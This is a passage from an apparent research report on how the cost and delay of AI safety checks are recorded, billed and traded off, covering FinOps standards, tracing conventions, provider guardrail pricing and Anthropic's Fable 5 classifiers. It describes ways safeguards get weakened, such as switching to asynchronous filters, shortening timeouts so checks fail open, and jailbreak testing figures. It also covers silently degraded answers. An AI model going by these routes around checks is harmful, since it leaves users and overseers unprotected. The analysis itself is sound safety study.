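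Version 1.5 of FOCUS, which the project plans to ratify in December 2026, would change part of this. According to the FinOps Foundation, the working draft adds the model's name, developer and version, separates input tokens from output tokens, and identifies the user, service account or API key behind each charge. A company that uses a model built only for safety checks could then look up that model's cost by name. The new version would still not separate a safety passage in the system prompt from other input tokens, and it does not cover reasoning tokens.

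The standard gives only weak support to the first claim. A bill in this format does not identify safety spending, so a finance analyst cannot pick out the most expensive safety items to cut, or exempt safety spending from an order to cut every team's costs by 10 percent. Version 1.5 would make dedicated checking models easier both to protect and to cut, but less distinct safeguards would remain as hard to see as they are now.

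### What vendors' surveys add

Two vendors of cost-management software have published surveys on how companies attribute AI spending. Both sell products meant to make spending more visible, so they have a commercial interest in finding that visibility is poor.

CloudZero surveyed 475 senior leaders at organisations that already use cloud services and AI heavily, and found that 78 percent include AI spending in their overall cloud expenses. In such a company, a safeguard's cost is part of an AI total that is itself part of a cloud total. The survey also found that the use of chargeback, in which teams pay for their share of the cloud bill, rose from 45 to 64 percent in a year. But a team may pay its share without knowing how much of it went on AI, let alone on safety checks.

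Harness's *State of AI in FinOps* (2026) draws on responses from 700 engineering leaders and practitioners at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Fifty-two percent said that nobody clearly owned AI costs. When asked who was accountable, 30 percent named platform or DevOps teams (the engineers who run shared systems), 27 percent a FinOps team, 23 percent finance and 19 percent engineering. If AI spending doubled overnight, 79 percent said they would need at least a full day to find the source. Such companies are unlikely to notice a safety check that adds 5 percent to their AI spending.

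Taken at face value, these answers count against the idea that companies cut safeguards because they watch costs so closely. So does the finding that 57 percent said their organisation encourages staff to maximise their use of AI regardless of its tangible value, which is pressure to spend. That pressure may still harm safeguards if a team pays for more model calls by spending less on everything around them, but the survey has no data on that.

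Harness also reports that respondents consider 26 percent of AI spending to be waste, which it describes as having "no measurable return". Much of it may be waste, but a classifier that guards against a rare harm also has no measurable return in most months. A company that applied this definition strictly would count the classifier as waste, along with idle servers. Harness does not break the figure down in a way that shows whether any respondents did this. Its numbers also need caution because the report gives both 47 and 13 percent as the share of organisations that fully enforce their AI cost policies.

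### How companies measure what they get for the money

Many practitioners try to relate cost to results because they know that token totals are a poor measure of value. The FinOps Foundation recommends measures such as cost per successful outcome, which is the full cost of a process, including failed and discarded attempts, divided by the number of results that meet a quality standard.

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions for $2,000, or 20 cents each, and 100 of the answers are harmful. If the company's quality standard doesn't cover harm, it counts all 10,000 as successes. The company then adds a check that costs $100 and blocks exactly the 100 harmful answers. The cost is now $2,100 for 9,900 successes, or 21.2 cents each, so the check appears to have made the assistant more expensive and less productive.

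A better quality standard would have counted harmful answers as failures even before the check was added. The cost per success without the check would then have been $2,000 divided by 9,900, or 20.2 cents. By this standard, the check no longer appears to reduce the number of successes, but it still raises the cost of each by about a cent. Harmful answers count equally as failures whether they are blocked or reach a customer. To show the check's benefit, the company would need to put a cost on the harmful answers that get through, and harm is hard to price. The Foundation advises pairing the cost with a separate measure of the outcome, which for a safeguard would have to include incidents.

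How practitioners name costs can matter too. *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026) lists five things that determine how many tokens a request uses. One is "retry and orchestration overhead", which covers failed calls, communication between agents, and validation passes, in which the system checks its own work. Storment, who directs the FinOps Foundation and the Tokenomics Foundation, is describing where tokens go and does not suggest removing validation. But companies want fewer failed calls, and a report that combines failed calls with validation passes would not show whether overhead fell because there were fewer failures or fewer checks.

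According to the Linux Foundation's announcement, the Tokenomics Foundation plans to develop a model of AI's total cost, including costs beyond tokens, and a standard method for calculating the cost of each call. Its framework for value will start with the share of work that AI completes without human involvement, compared with what the process costs today. By that measure, an agent that waits for a person to approve each refund would score worse than one that sends refunds unchecked, unless the framework also counts mistaken refunds. The announced plans include no measure of harm prevented, though the Tokenomics Foundation is new and its working groups could add one.

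### Guidance in favour of paying for checks

FinOps guidance supports some spending that has no visible return. The FinOps Foundation holds that the cost of a robust system for evaluating AI "is almost always less" than the cost of the quality failures it prevents, and it counts tools for safety tests and simulated attacks as part of evaluation. Poor answers raise costs because users ask again and use more tokens, failed automated processes have to run again, and employees spend time correcting errors. The Foundation therefore wants companies to treat the tests for declining quality that they run after each model or prompt change as a way to control costs.

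The guidance is good evidence that the Foundation, the profession's leading body, recognises the value of prevention, but weaker evidence that checks pay for themselves, because it gives no figures. The cost of evaluation also depends more on how often a team tests than on how many customers use the product, unlike the cost of a classifier that runs on every request. The failures in the Foundation's argument all cost the company money. A harmful answer that a user accepts causes no repeated question, failed process or correction, so the argument gives a company less reason to pay for preventing it.

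The same guidance calls observability "non-negotiable" for any AI system in live use, but says this category is "frequently the last one funded". Both statements are practitioners' judgments, not survey findings. Even if a company follows the advice, its records may not help much with safety. The Foundation tells FinOps staff to insist on seeing cost per use case, token breakdowns, GPU use, and error and retry rates, but a company could track all of these without counting attempts at misuse.

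Prominent practitioners also warn against judging AI by cost alone. Storment writes that doing so "tends toward false economies", and Mike Fuller of the Tokenomics Foundation told TFiR, a technology news site, that some ways of saving money affect the quality of the work. Some cost teams appear to accept this in practice. One respondent to the FinOps Foundation's survey had made 97 percent of the possible savings shown in a cost-optimisation tool and deliberately left the other 3 percent for business reasons. The survey report does not give those reasons or connect them with safety.

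## How safety checks appear as delay

The traces that engineers use record how long each step of a request takes, so a safety check can stand out in them even when its cost is hidden in a monthly token total. Traces are therefore better evidence than billing data for the first claim, that companies record a safeguard's cost separately. How clearly a check stands out depends on the tracing software and where the check runs.

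### What a trace records about a check

OpenTelemetry publishes a shared set of names for the fields that tracing tools record. Its *Gen AI* conventions list the fields for generative AI, including the model's name, the numbers of input, output and reasoning tokens, and the time until the first piece of a streamed reply arrives. They also name nine kinds of operation, such as chatting, running a tool and retrieving documents. None of the nine is a safety check, though software makers may add their own names.

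The list has no field for prevented harm either. The closest are the evaluation fields, which hold the name of a test, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. A team could store a safety check's result there, but counting those results would have the same limits as counting blocked requests.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the status of these conventions as "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that they now have their own repository, so a later version may add safety checks.

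Some makers of tracing tools already give safety checks their own type of record. Langfuse's *Observation Types* describes ten types for the steps of a trace, including "guardrail", for components that protect against malicious content or attempts to get around a model's rules. An engineer can filter traces by type and see every check at once. In one example, the record shows that a check blocked a question about making explosives, along with the reason and the category of harm, but a developer has to write the code that stores those details. Microsoft offers a similar span in its own OpenTelemetry package and recommends placing it under the step the check protects, such as a model call or a tool call.

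Tracing tools may record the time and tokens a check uses more readily than why it blocked something. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a team can collect token counts just by turning on tracing. In the newer of its two engines, the team sees the reason for a block only if it also turns on recording of message content, which is off by default because the text may be sensitive. An engineer may therefore know that a check takes 80 milliseconds and blocks three requests in a thousand, but not whether it blocked the right ones. This supports the second claim, that companies do not record a safeguard's benefit in the same way, although the gap comes from a concern for privacy and a team can narrow it by changing a setting. Companies may also keep only a sample of their traces, which makes rare blocks easy to miss.

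### What the standard measurements miss

Engineers also chart metrics, which summarise many requests. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* requires tools to record how long each operation takes. It recommends counting tokens and, for streamed replies, measuring the time until the first chunk of text arrives. That last measurement starts when the application sends its request to the model, so it excludes any check that a shop's own software runs on the question beforehand, even though the customer waits for it. The measurement does include the delay from a filter that the provider runs inside its service, which makes the model look slow.

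The conventions also recommend sorting times into ranges whose boundaries double at each step. A chart of those ranges wouldn't show a check that lengthened a wait from 400 to 500 milliseconds, because both times fall between 320 and 640. A check that calls a language model may also count as a "chat" operation, like the main reply. If the same model does both jobs, a chart by operation and model combines their times.

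A team that relies on these summaries could miss a check that would be obvious in a single trace. The first claim therefore holds for teams that read traces and label their checks, but much less well for teams that look only at standard charts.

### Percentiles, budgets and the critical path

Engineers often judge speed by percentiles because an average can hide a few very slow requests. If the 99th percentile is two seconds, 99 in 100 requests finish within two seconds and the other may take much longer.

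The choice of percentile can change how much delay a check appears to add. Suppose every reply starts after 400 milliseconds, and the team adds a cascade, in which a fast check spends 20 milliseconds on every request and passes 2 percent of requests to a slower check that takes a second. The median, or 50th percentile, rises to 420 milliseconds, and the average rises to 440. The 99th percentile more than triples, to 1,420 milliseconds, but a team with a target only for the median would hardly notice the cascade.

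A latency budget is a limit on the total wait, which engineers divide among the steps. If the first text must appear within 500 milliseconds, a team might allow 400 for the main model and 50 for the network, leaving 50 for everything else. A 100-millisecond safety check doesn't fit, however much harm it prevents. If the team switches to a main model that takes 450 milliseconds, even a 10-millisecond check that used to fit no longer does. But a budget can also protect safeguards. If a team reserves 100 milliseconds for safety from the start, its engineers have a reason to find a check that fits, and nobody gains by removing it unless the team reassigns the time.

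The critical path is the chain of steps, each waiting for the one before, that determines when a request finishes. A check that runs beside the model and finishes first is off the critical path, so removing it would save no time. When the newer engine in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails runs input checks alongside the model, it records which finished first, so customers can work out how often the model had to wait for a check.

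### One reply with the check in different places

Suppose a model produces its first text after 400 milliseconds and finishes its reply after 4 seconds. Each row of the table below adds one check, which takes 100 milliseconds each time it runs. The figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | First visible text | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Input check, before the model starts | 0.5 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
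| Input check, in parallel with the model | 0.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Output check that reads the whole reply | 4.1 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Output check on ten equal pieces in turn | 0.86 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Output check after the text has gone to the user | 0.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

If a model takes 400 milliseconds to show its first text and 4 seconds to finish its reply, a 100-millisecond input check that runs before the model starts makes the user wait 25 percent longer for the first text but only 2.5 percent longer for the full reply. If the same check runs in parallel with the model, it finishes 300 milliseconds before the first text is ready, so the user doesn't notice it. A parallel check that took 600 milliseconds would delay the first text by 200 milliseconds, but the reply would still finish at 4 seconds.

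The output check that reads the whole reply has a much larger effect, delaying the first visible text by 3.7 seconds. Its span in the trace lasts only a tenth of a second. For the rest of the delay, the model is writing text that the user can't yet see. An engineer who compares span lengths will therefore think the check adds almost no delay, even though it makes the time to first visible text ten times longer.

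Checking the reply in pieces avoids most of that delay. The model finishes the first tenth of its text after 0.76 seconds, and the user sees it 0.1 seconds later. However, harm may become clear only when the pieces are read together. If the check rereads everything so far each time, it reads one tenth of the reply, then two tenths, and so on up to ten tenths, for a total of 5.5 times the reply's length. Checking in pieces could therefore look good to engineers while multiplying the token bill that finance sees.

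### What faster checking gives up

By default, Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models on Azure, its cloud service, holds back streamed text in this way. 陆 (2023), in *problem with streaming chat api*, complained on Microsoft's support forum that text seemed to arrive in lines instead of a steady stream. Another user blamed the filter and suggested applying for permission to disable it. Gavro (2023), in *Azure OpenAI stream with functions doesn't work*, posted a test in which two lines of output arrived first and the other 262 came together four seconds later. A Microsoft employee confirmed that filtering could affect streaming, especially in Asian languages, and said customers could apply to have moderation adjusted while the company worked on improvements.

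Microsoft later added an asynchronous filter, which any customer can choose. Like the one on Amazon's Bedrock, it checks text only after sending it. Microsoft's documentation lists the added delay as zero, but the filter's warning can come up to about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) late, so a user could read an entire short harmful answer before the application receives a warning. AWS describes Bedrock's slower default mode as more accurate. OpenAI also runs some of its safety reasoning asynchronously.

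Developers have recommended the faster setting to one another as a fix. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user suspected the content filter and pointed to the asynchronous option. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit for building AI applications, repeats users' advice to switch the output filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". It also suggests a function that smooths the text stream without changing the filter.

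These pages are good evidence that developers notice the delay, attribute it to a safeguard and recommend weakening the safeguard. They don't show how many teams followed the advice or whether any weighed the risk first. They also don't show that accounts or dashboards prompted the change, since anyone watching the screen could see the text arriving in bursts.

In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, input checks run in parallel with the agent by default, but developers can make the agent wait for the check to finish. OpenAI recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, the check blocks 1 percent of them, and each call to the main model costs two cents. Running a 100-millisecond check first avoids 100 model calls and saves $2, but it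 adds 1,000 seconds to users' combined waiting time. Finance would slightly prefer running the check first, and engineers would probably prefer running it in parallel. Neither figure includes the damage if an agent issues a fraudulent refund before a parallel check can stop it.

A team can limit that danger without slowing every answer. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tools that have real effects, partly because its input checks run only for the first agent in a chain. A shop could run checks while the model answers ordinary questions, and delay only refunds until their checks finish.

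Teams can also reduce delay without giving up protection by running independent checks at the same time. Three checks that take 60, 80 and 100 milliseconds need 240 milliseconds in sequence but only 100 together. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this, but warns of errors when a check changes the input. For example, if one check removes a customer's card number while another is reading the message, the result may depend on which finishes first.

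### The rollback of ChatGPT's router

In December 2025, OpenAI removed a safeguard from ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The safeguard was part of a router that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each message. When a message showed signs of mental distress, the router sent it to a reasoning model that OpenAI said responded better to such messages. OpenAI had introduced the router with GPT-5 that August, and it soon drew complaints. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said it had fixed faulty routing, and that it brought back an earlier model, GPT-4o, for some paying users.

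Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes OpenAI's December 11 release note, which announced the end of "automatic model switching for reasoning" for users of ChatGPT's free version and $5-a-month Go plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

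Slow answers seem to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to roll back the GPT-5 router. An unnamed source told the magazine WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The evidence on cost is less direct. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Reasoning costs more, so The Decoder and Gizmodo both treat savings as part of the explanation. OpenAI cited user choice and feedback that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

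OpenAI also stopped routing sensitive conversations for these users. It justified this by saying GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety tests. Google gave a similar reason for turning off Gemini's adjustable filters by default.

The removal is documented, but the reason for removing the safety function remains uncertain. A router that acted only on signs of distress would presumably have slowed far fewer conversations, so complaints about slow answers don't explain why OpenAI dropped that function too. The new model may have made it unnecessary, as OpenAI suggests, or OpenAI may have dropped it because it was part of an expensive and unpopular feature. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing GPT-5.2 Instant's replies to people in distress with those of the reasoning model that would otherwise have answered them. An improvement over the previous Instant model would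 not be enough. The case supports the third claim, that teams act on what they record, only in a broad sense, because the figure that reportedly counted against the router was the number of daily users, not latency or cloud costs.

OpenAI said it might restore the router for free users once the technology improved. According to the August 14 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free and Go users can select "Think" on the web for harder questions. That suggests reasoning was still at least partly a manual choice eight months later, but the entry doesn't mention sensitive conversations.

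### When a check runs out of time

A check can also fail to return a result because its server is overloaded or the message is unusually long. Engineers set a timeout, after which the system stops waiting. A fail-open system then lets the request through unchecked, while a fail-closed system blocks it.

Suppose a product handles a million requests a month, and its safety check exceeds a 200-millisecond timeout on 1 percent of them. One request in a thousand is harmful, and the check normally catches 90 percent of those. About 10 of the 10,000 requests that time out are harmful. If the product fails open, allowing requests that time out, it lets through about 9 that the check would have caught. If it fails closed, refusing those requests, it stops all 10 but also refuses about 9,990 harmless ones.

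Those numbers might justify failing open for a chatbot that gives cooking advice, but not for an agent that can transfer money. They also apply only if harmful requests are no more likely than others to time out, but an attacker who discovers that very long messages overwhelm the check can send them deliberately. For agents that carry out authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review of an action times out or becomes unavailable. When a person has to approve an action, its toolkit can save the paused task and resume it later, so the system doesn't have to fail open or closed because the reviewer is slow.

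A fail-closed check also carries a commercial risk, because the whole product goes down whenever the checking service does. This gives engineers a strong reason to choose fail-open.

A team can weaken a fail-open check just by shortening its timeout. If the team cuts the timeout from 200 to 120 milliseconds and the share of requests that time out rises from 1 to 10 percent, then 100,000 requests a month go unchecked. About 90 harmful ones get through because of timeouts, up from 9. The slowest replies arrive up to 80 milliseconds sooner and the number of blocked requests falls, so the team may conclude from its charts that the product has become faster and attacks rarer. It could find the cause by counting timeouts, which OpenTelemetry gives as an example of an error type that tools can record. A fail-closed check would refuse 100,000 requests after the same change, and customers' complaints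 would make the problem hard to miss.

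## How AI providers bill for safety checks

Engineers can time a safety check on any platform, but not every provider charges for one. Some charge by the amount of text checked, while others include the check with the model or give it away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also covers some of the costs that its checks cause. These differences affect whether companies can record a safeguard's cost separately and how much a team saves by removing it.

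| Service | Charge for the check | Can the customer switch it off? | Saving on the provider's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A price for each filter, by length of text | Yes | The whole charge |
| Google Model Armor | A price per token above a free allowance | Yes | The whole charge, or nothing within the allowance |
| Azure's default filter | Unclear, possibly none | Only with Microsoft's approval | Nothing, if the filter is free |
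| Azure's filter for serverless models | Sometimes a separate charge | Yes | That charge |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | None | Yes | Nothing |
| Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable | None, though some blocked requests cost money | No | None available |

### Checks with their own price

AWS charges for Bedrock Guardrails, its set of filters for rented models, by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the filters for harmful content and for topics the customer wants to exclude each cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, and a filter for personal information costs $0.10. Customers pay only for the filters they use.

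In AWS's example, a customer-support chatbot answers 1,000 questions an hour and uses the first two filters. Each 200-character question counts as one text unit, and each 1,500-character reply counts as two. The filters therefore cost $0.90 an hour, or $648 over a 30-day month of continuous use.

This arrangement fits the first claim well, because a finance analyst can see what the filters cost. The filters are also easy to remove. Customers apply a guardrail by referring to it when they call a model, as AWS explains, so a team can just leave out the reference.

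The filters' $0.90 an hour can be a small or large expense, depending on the price of the main model. Suppose each question uses 500 input tokens, including the system prompt, and 350 output tokens. At AWS's prices for the eastern US, answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, an expensive OpenAI model available through Bedrock, would cost $14.30 an hour, and the two filters would add 6 percent. Answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model from the same family, would cost $0.57 an hour, and the filters would add 157 percent. A team that switched from Sol to Luna to save money would find that the filters had become its largest cost, although the risk might be no lower.

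AWS doesn't charge for filters that match listed words or character patterns. A team could save the whole $648 by replacing the two paid filters with a word list, and still report accurately that it uses Bedrock Guardrails. AWS also sells some checks through a separate interface, where customers can buy the harmful-content filter for $0.07 per 1,000 text units without the $0.08 filter for attempts to trick the model. Itemised prices help customers avoid paying for checks they don't need, but also make it easier to drop part of the protection.

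Google's equivalent, Model Armor, works with models from any company. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after a free allowance of 2 million a month. If AWS's example chatbot sent about 400 tokens per question for checking, the checks would use 288 million tokens a month and cost about $29. That is less than a twentieth of the Bedrock charge, though the two services don't check for exactly the same things. Some subscriptions to Google's security software include 3 billion tokens a month, which would otherwise cost about $300, so a subscriber who stays below that limit saves no money by checking less text.

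Microsoft sells a standalone checking service, Azure AI Content Safety, which also counts text in blocks of up to 1,000 characters. Turbo360, a vendor of cost-management software, gives the price as $0.38 per 1,000 blocks. At that rate, the example chatbot would pay about $821 a month. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* lists a free tier of 5,000 blocks a month, but the service stops when a customer reaches the limit. The example chatbot would reach it in 100 minutes. If the chatbot's developers had set it to fail open, it could run unchecked for the rest of the month even though nobody had decided to remove the check.

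### Filters that come with the model

Customers have had trouble finding out whether Azure's default filter costs extra. Singh (2025) asked about this on Microsoft's support forum in *Are we charged of the customized or the defaultV2 content filter applied*, and a volunteer moderator replied that the default filter came at no additional cost.

Jonathan (2026), in *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety*, asked a similar question about Guardrails, the system through which Azure now applies its filters. This time, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that Guardrails itself was free, but that Microsoft billed the checks Guardrails ran as Content Safety usage. According to an AI-generated answer in the same thread, the documentation it drew on did not settle the question.

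The two moderators may have had different settings in mind, and a forum reply is weaker evidence than a price list. A customer who gets approval to turn off the default filter saves nothing if the first moderator was right, and saves the Content Safety charge if the second was. Either way, customers who can't tell whether a filter costs them anything will struggle to record its cost, which counts against the first claim.

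Microsoft has a different arrangement for models that customers deploy through Azure's older portal as serverless APIs, without managing the servers themselves. According to *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the safety filter is on by default, Microsoft may bill for it separately, and customers can turn it off on the deployment's details page. If the filter blocks something, the customer pays for both the check and the model call. A team trying to save money can therefore turn the filter off most easily where it may be billed separately.

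Microsoft's approval rule also leaves customers some ways to weaken the checks. Any customer can choose the asynchronous filter, which lets users see text before the check finishes. Customers can also give an agent its own controls, which completely replace those attached to its model. Microsoft explains that the agent's tool calls then go unscanned unless the customer has included a check for them.

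### A free check that developers have to add

OpenAI offers developers a moderation endpoint, a service that scores text and images for harms such as harassment, violence and self-harm. Developers can send text to it directly or request its scores along with a model's reply. The endpoint is free for users of the company's API and doesn't count toward their monthly usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, so a team that stops using it saves nothing on its OpenAI bill.

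Customers still spend money and staff time to use the check. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't block anything by itself, so developers have to write software that reads the scores and decides what to do. If that software discards a harmful reply, the customer has already paid for the tokens. When a model streams its reply, the scores arrive only after the whole reply is ready, so a product that waits for them can't show the reply as it is generated. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need adjusting, which takes staff time.

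Because OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, it could help separate the effect of a provider's charge from other reasons for dropping a check. A team that removes it may be responding to delay, maintenance work or false positives, but not to a charge for moderation. The lack of a charge also makes a removal harder to notice. A finance analyst could see the cost of a paid Bedrock filter fall to zero after a developer deleted it, but the invoice would show no such change if the developer deleted the call to OpenAI's endpoint.

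### What a blocked request costs on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that check every request for misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Customers could have a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer blocked requests, an arrangement Anthropic calls fallback. Customers can't turn off the classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't charge separately for running them. People who use Claude's apps can turn off automatic fallback, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

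After a block, a customer might still pay for the attempt that the classifiers stopped, and then pay again for another model to read the conversation. The second charge can be large because each model has its own cache, where the provider stores its work on earlier text to reuse for the next message. Storing this work, called a cache write, costs 125 percent of the model's base input price if the storage lasts five minutes, or 200 percent if it lasts an hour. Reusing it, called a cache read, costs 10 percent. Switching from Fable to Opus normally requires a new cache write for the whole conversation.

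*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) set out rules that removed most of the cost of a blocked request and of its retry. Anthropic would not charge for input tokens if it blocked a request before the model produced any output. It would also bill the retry on Opus 4.8 as a cache read instead of a cache write.

Suppose Fable 5 has already cached a 100,000-token conversation. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, twice the price of Opus, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The table uses those prices and leaves out the newest message and the final reply.

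| Billing rules | Blocked attempt on Fable 5 | Retry on Opus 4.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules, five-minute cache | $0.10 | $0.625 | $0.725 |
| No special rules, one-hour cache | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| June 2026 rules | $0 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Current rules, biology block | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| Current rules, cyberattack block | $0 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

For a product with 1,000 such blocks a month, the blocks would have cost $50 under the June rules, compared with $725 or $1,100 without those rules. The rules therefore removed much of the financial cost of false positives, which were a serious problem at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

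Anthropic has since changed the first rule. Its *Refusals and fallback* lists three categories in which it now charges for requests blocked before any output: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. Blocks for cyberattacks and general harms remain free. If Anthropic blocks a reply partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

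Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who tries thousands of versions of a forbidden request now has to pay for each one. Anthropic chose the categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it had retrained its biology classifier a month earlier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.

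The remaining mistakes cost customers more than before. If the biology classifier wrongly blocks a request containing an uncached 100,000-token document, the customer pays $1.00 at the launch price. Under the June rules, the customer would have paid nothing. Customers can't remove the check to avoid this cost, but they can choose a different model.

The retry discount still applies, and Anthropic gives it automatically if its own system handles the fallback. Developers who write their own retry code must return, within five minutes, a credit token that comes with the refusal. They must also leave the parts of the request that shape the prompt unchanged, as Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains. If they don't, they pay the full price of the cache write. A coding mistake can therefore make a safeguard look much more expensive than it needs to be.

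### The record of which model answered

Each response includes a usage record that lists every attempt, the model that made it and the tokens it used. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, Fable 5 received 408 input tokens and produced no output, and then Opus 4.8 received 412 and produced 264. The totals at the top of the record cover only the Opus attempt. A team that reads only those totals will miss the tokens used in Fable's blocked attempt, and one that logs the model it requested will mistake Opus's answers for Fable's.

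A team can also overestimate the cost if it multiplies every token in the record by its price, because the record includes tokens from blocked attempts even when Anthropic doesn't charge for them. To get the right figure, the team needs to check each block's category, which the response also gives.

Counting fallback answers can overstate the number of blocks. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, to avoid repeating an attempt that would probably fail. The record marks those answers as fallbacks but shows no new block. If Opus answers one blocked message and then nine more in the same conversation, the record contains ten fallback answers but only one block.

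Blocks can affect error rates too. When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the application receives an error code, according to Microsoft's *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app*. Anthropic returns a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Two products with the same number of blocks could therefore report very different error rates, and a team with an error-rate target would have an extra reason to loosen the filter on Azure.

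Anthropic's records give customers more detail than a monthly token total because they link a block's cost to its category. Like other counts of blocks, they only partly measure the safeguard's benefit.

### The safeguards that Anthropic made visible

Anthropic launched one set of Fable 5 safeguards without notifying the users they affected. The system card, a technical document published with the model, disclosed that they would limit its help with developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic would weaken Fable's answers by methods such as changing the prompt, instead of switching to Opus. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026).

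AI researchers objected that they couldn't trust a model that might secretly give them worse answers. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic released the model on a Tuesday and reversed course late on Wednesday. Anthropic said it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

Hiding a safeguard can improve security, because attackers use visible blocks to learn which requests get through. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer loses information it needs to improve the safeguard. Customers would also presumably have paid Fable's full price for a weakened answer, and the usage record would have looked normal, so neither finance staff nor engineers could have measured what the safeguard cost them. After public criticism, Anthropic kept the restriction but changed how it worked, so the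 case is not an example of a company removing a safeguard to save money.

### Does a separate price reduce use?

Economists would expect a separate price to discourage some customers from using an optional check. A large price cut by AWS in December 2024 offers a way to test this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80 percent for the harmful-content filter and 85 percent for the excluded-topics filter, which brought both to their current price. They had therefore cost $0.75 and $1.00 per 1,000 text units. At those prices, the two filters would have cost $3,780 a month for AWS's example chatbot, instead of $648.

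AWS said the price cut would help customers "accelerate the use of responsible AI". The announcement gives no usage figures, so it doesn't show that more customers adopted the filters or that the old prices had put them off. AWS may have cut prices because of competitors or because its own costs fell.

AWS could investigate this by using its own records to compare the share of model calls that used the two filters whose prices were cut, before and after the change, with the same figures for filters whose prices stayed the same. If use of the two filters rose more, their earlier prices had probably limited their use. Records of customers who dropped a filter before the cut and restored it soon afterward would be especially informative.

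Comparing providers would be less reliable because their safety checks differ in more than price. Azure's default filter may well cover a larger share of traffic than Bedrock's optional ones, but that could be because customers need permission to remove it. OpenAI's endpoint is free and, like Bedrock's filters, optional, but developers have to write extra code to act on its scores, which could discourage them from using it.

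Including a safety check in the price of a model moves the incentive to economise from the customer to the provider. The provider pays for the computing, so it saves money on every request if it makes the check smaller or turns it off. Its decision can also affect all its customers at once, as Google's did when it turned Gemini's adjustable filters off by default, although Google did not give cost as the reason.

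## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about the compute their safeguards use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for the compute their safeguards use. Anthropic's are more detailed, because its researchers redesigned one safeguard several times and measured its compute, refusals and resistance to attack after each change.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's checks against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written "constitution" that sets out what the model may and may not help with.

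According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute. An updated version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. In Anthropic's tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased compute by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse a further 0.38 percent of requests.

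Researchers have disagreed about whether that overhead was acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the system, reported that the added compute and refusals "maintain deployment viability". *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), said that they had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Mrinank Sharma is an author of both papers. The later judgment covers the refusals as well as the compute, so it doesn't show that the 23.7 percent compute overhead was too much by itself. The assessment may have changed because a more efficient design had become available.

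### Three changes to the design

The January 2026 redesign first replaced the classifiers that examined prompts and replies separately, because further testing had exposed weaknesses in that approach. The new exchange classifier reads the prompt and then checks the reply in batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the safeguard used 50 percent more compute because a larger classifier now had to read the replies.

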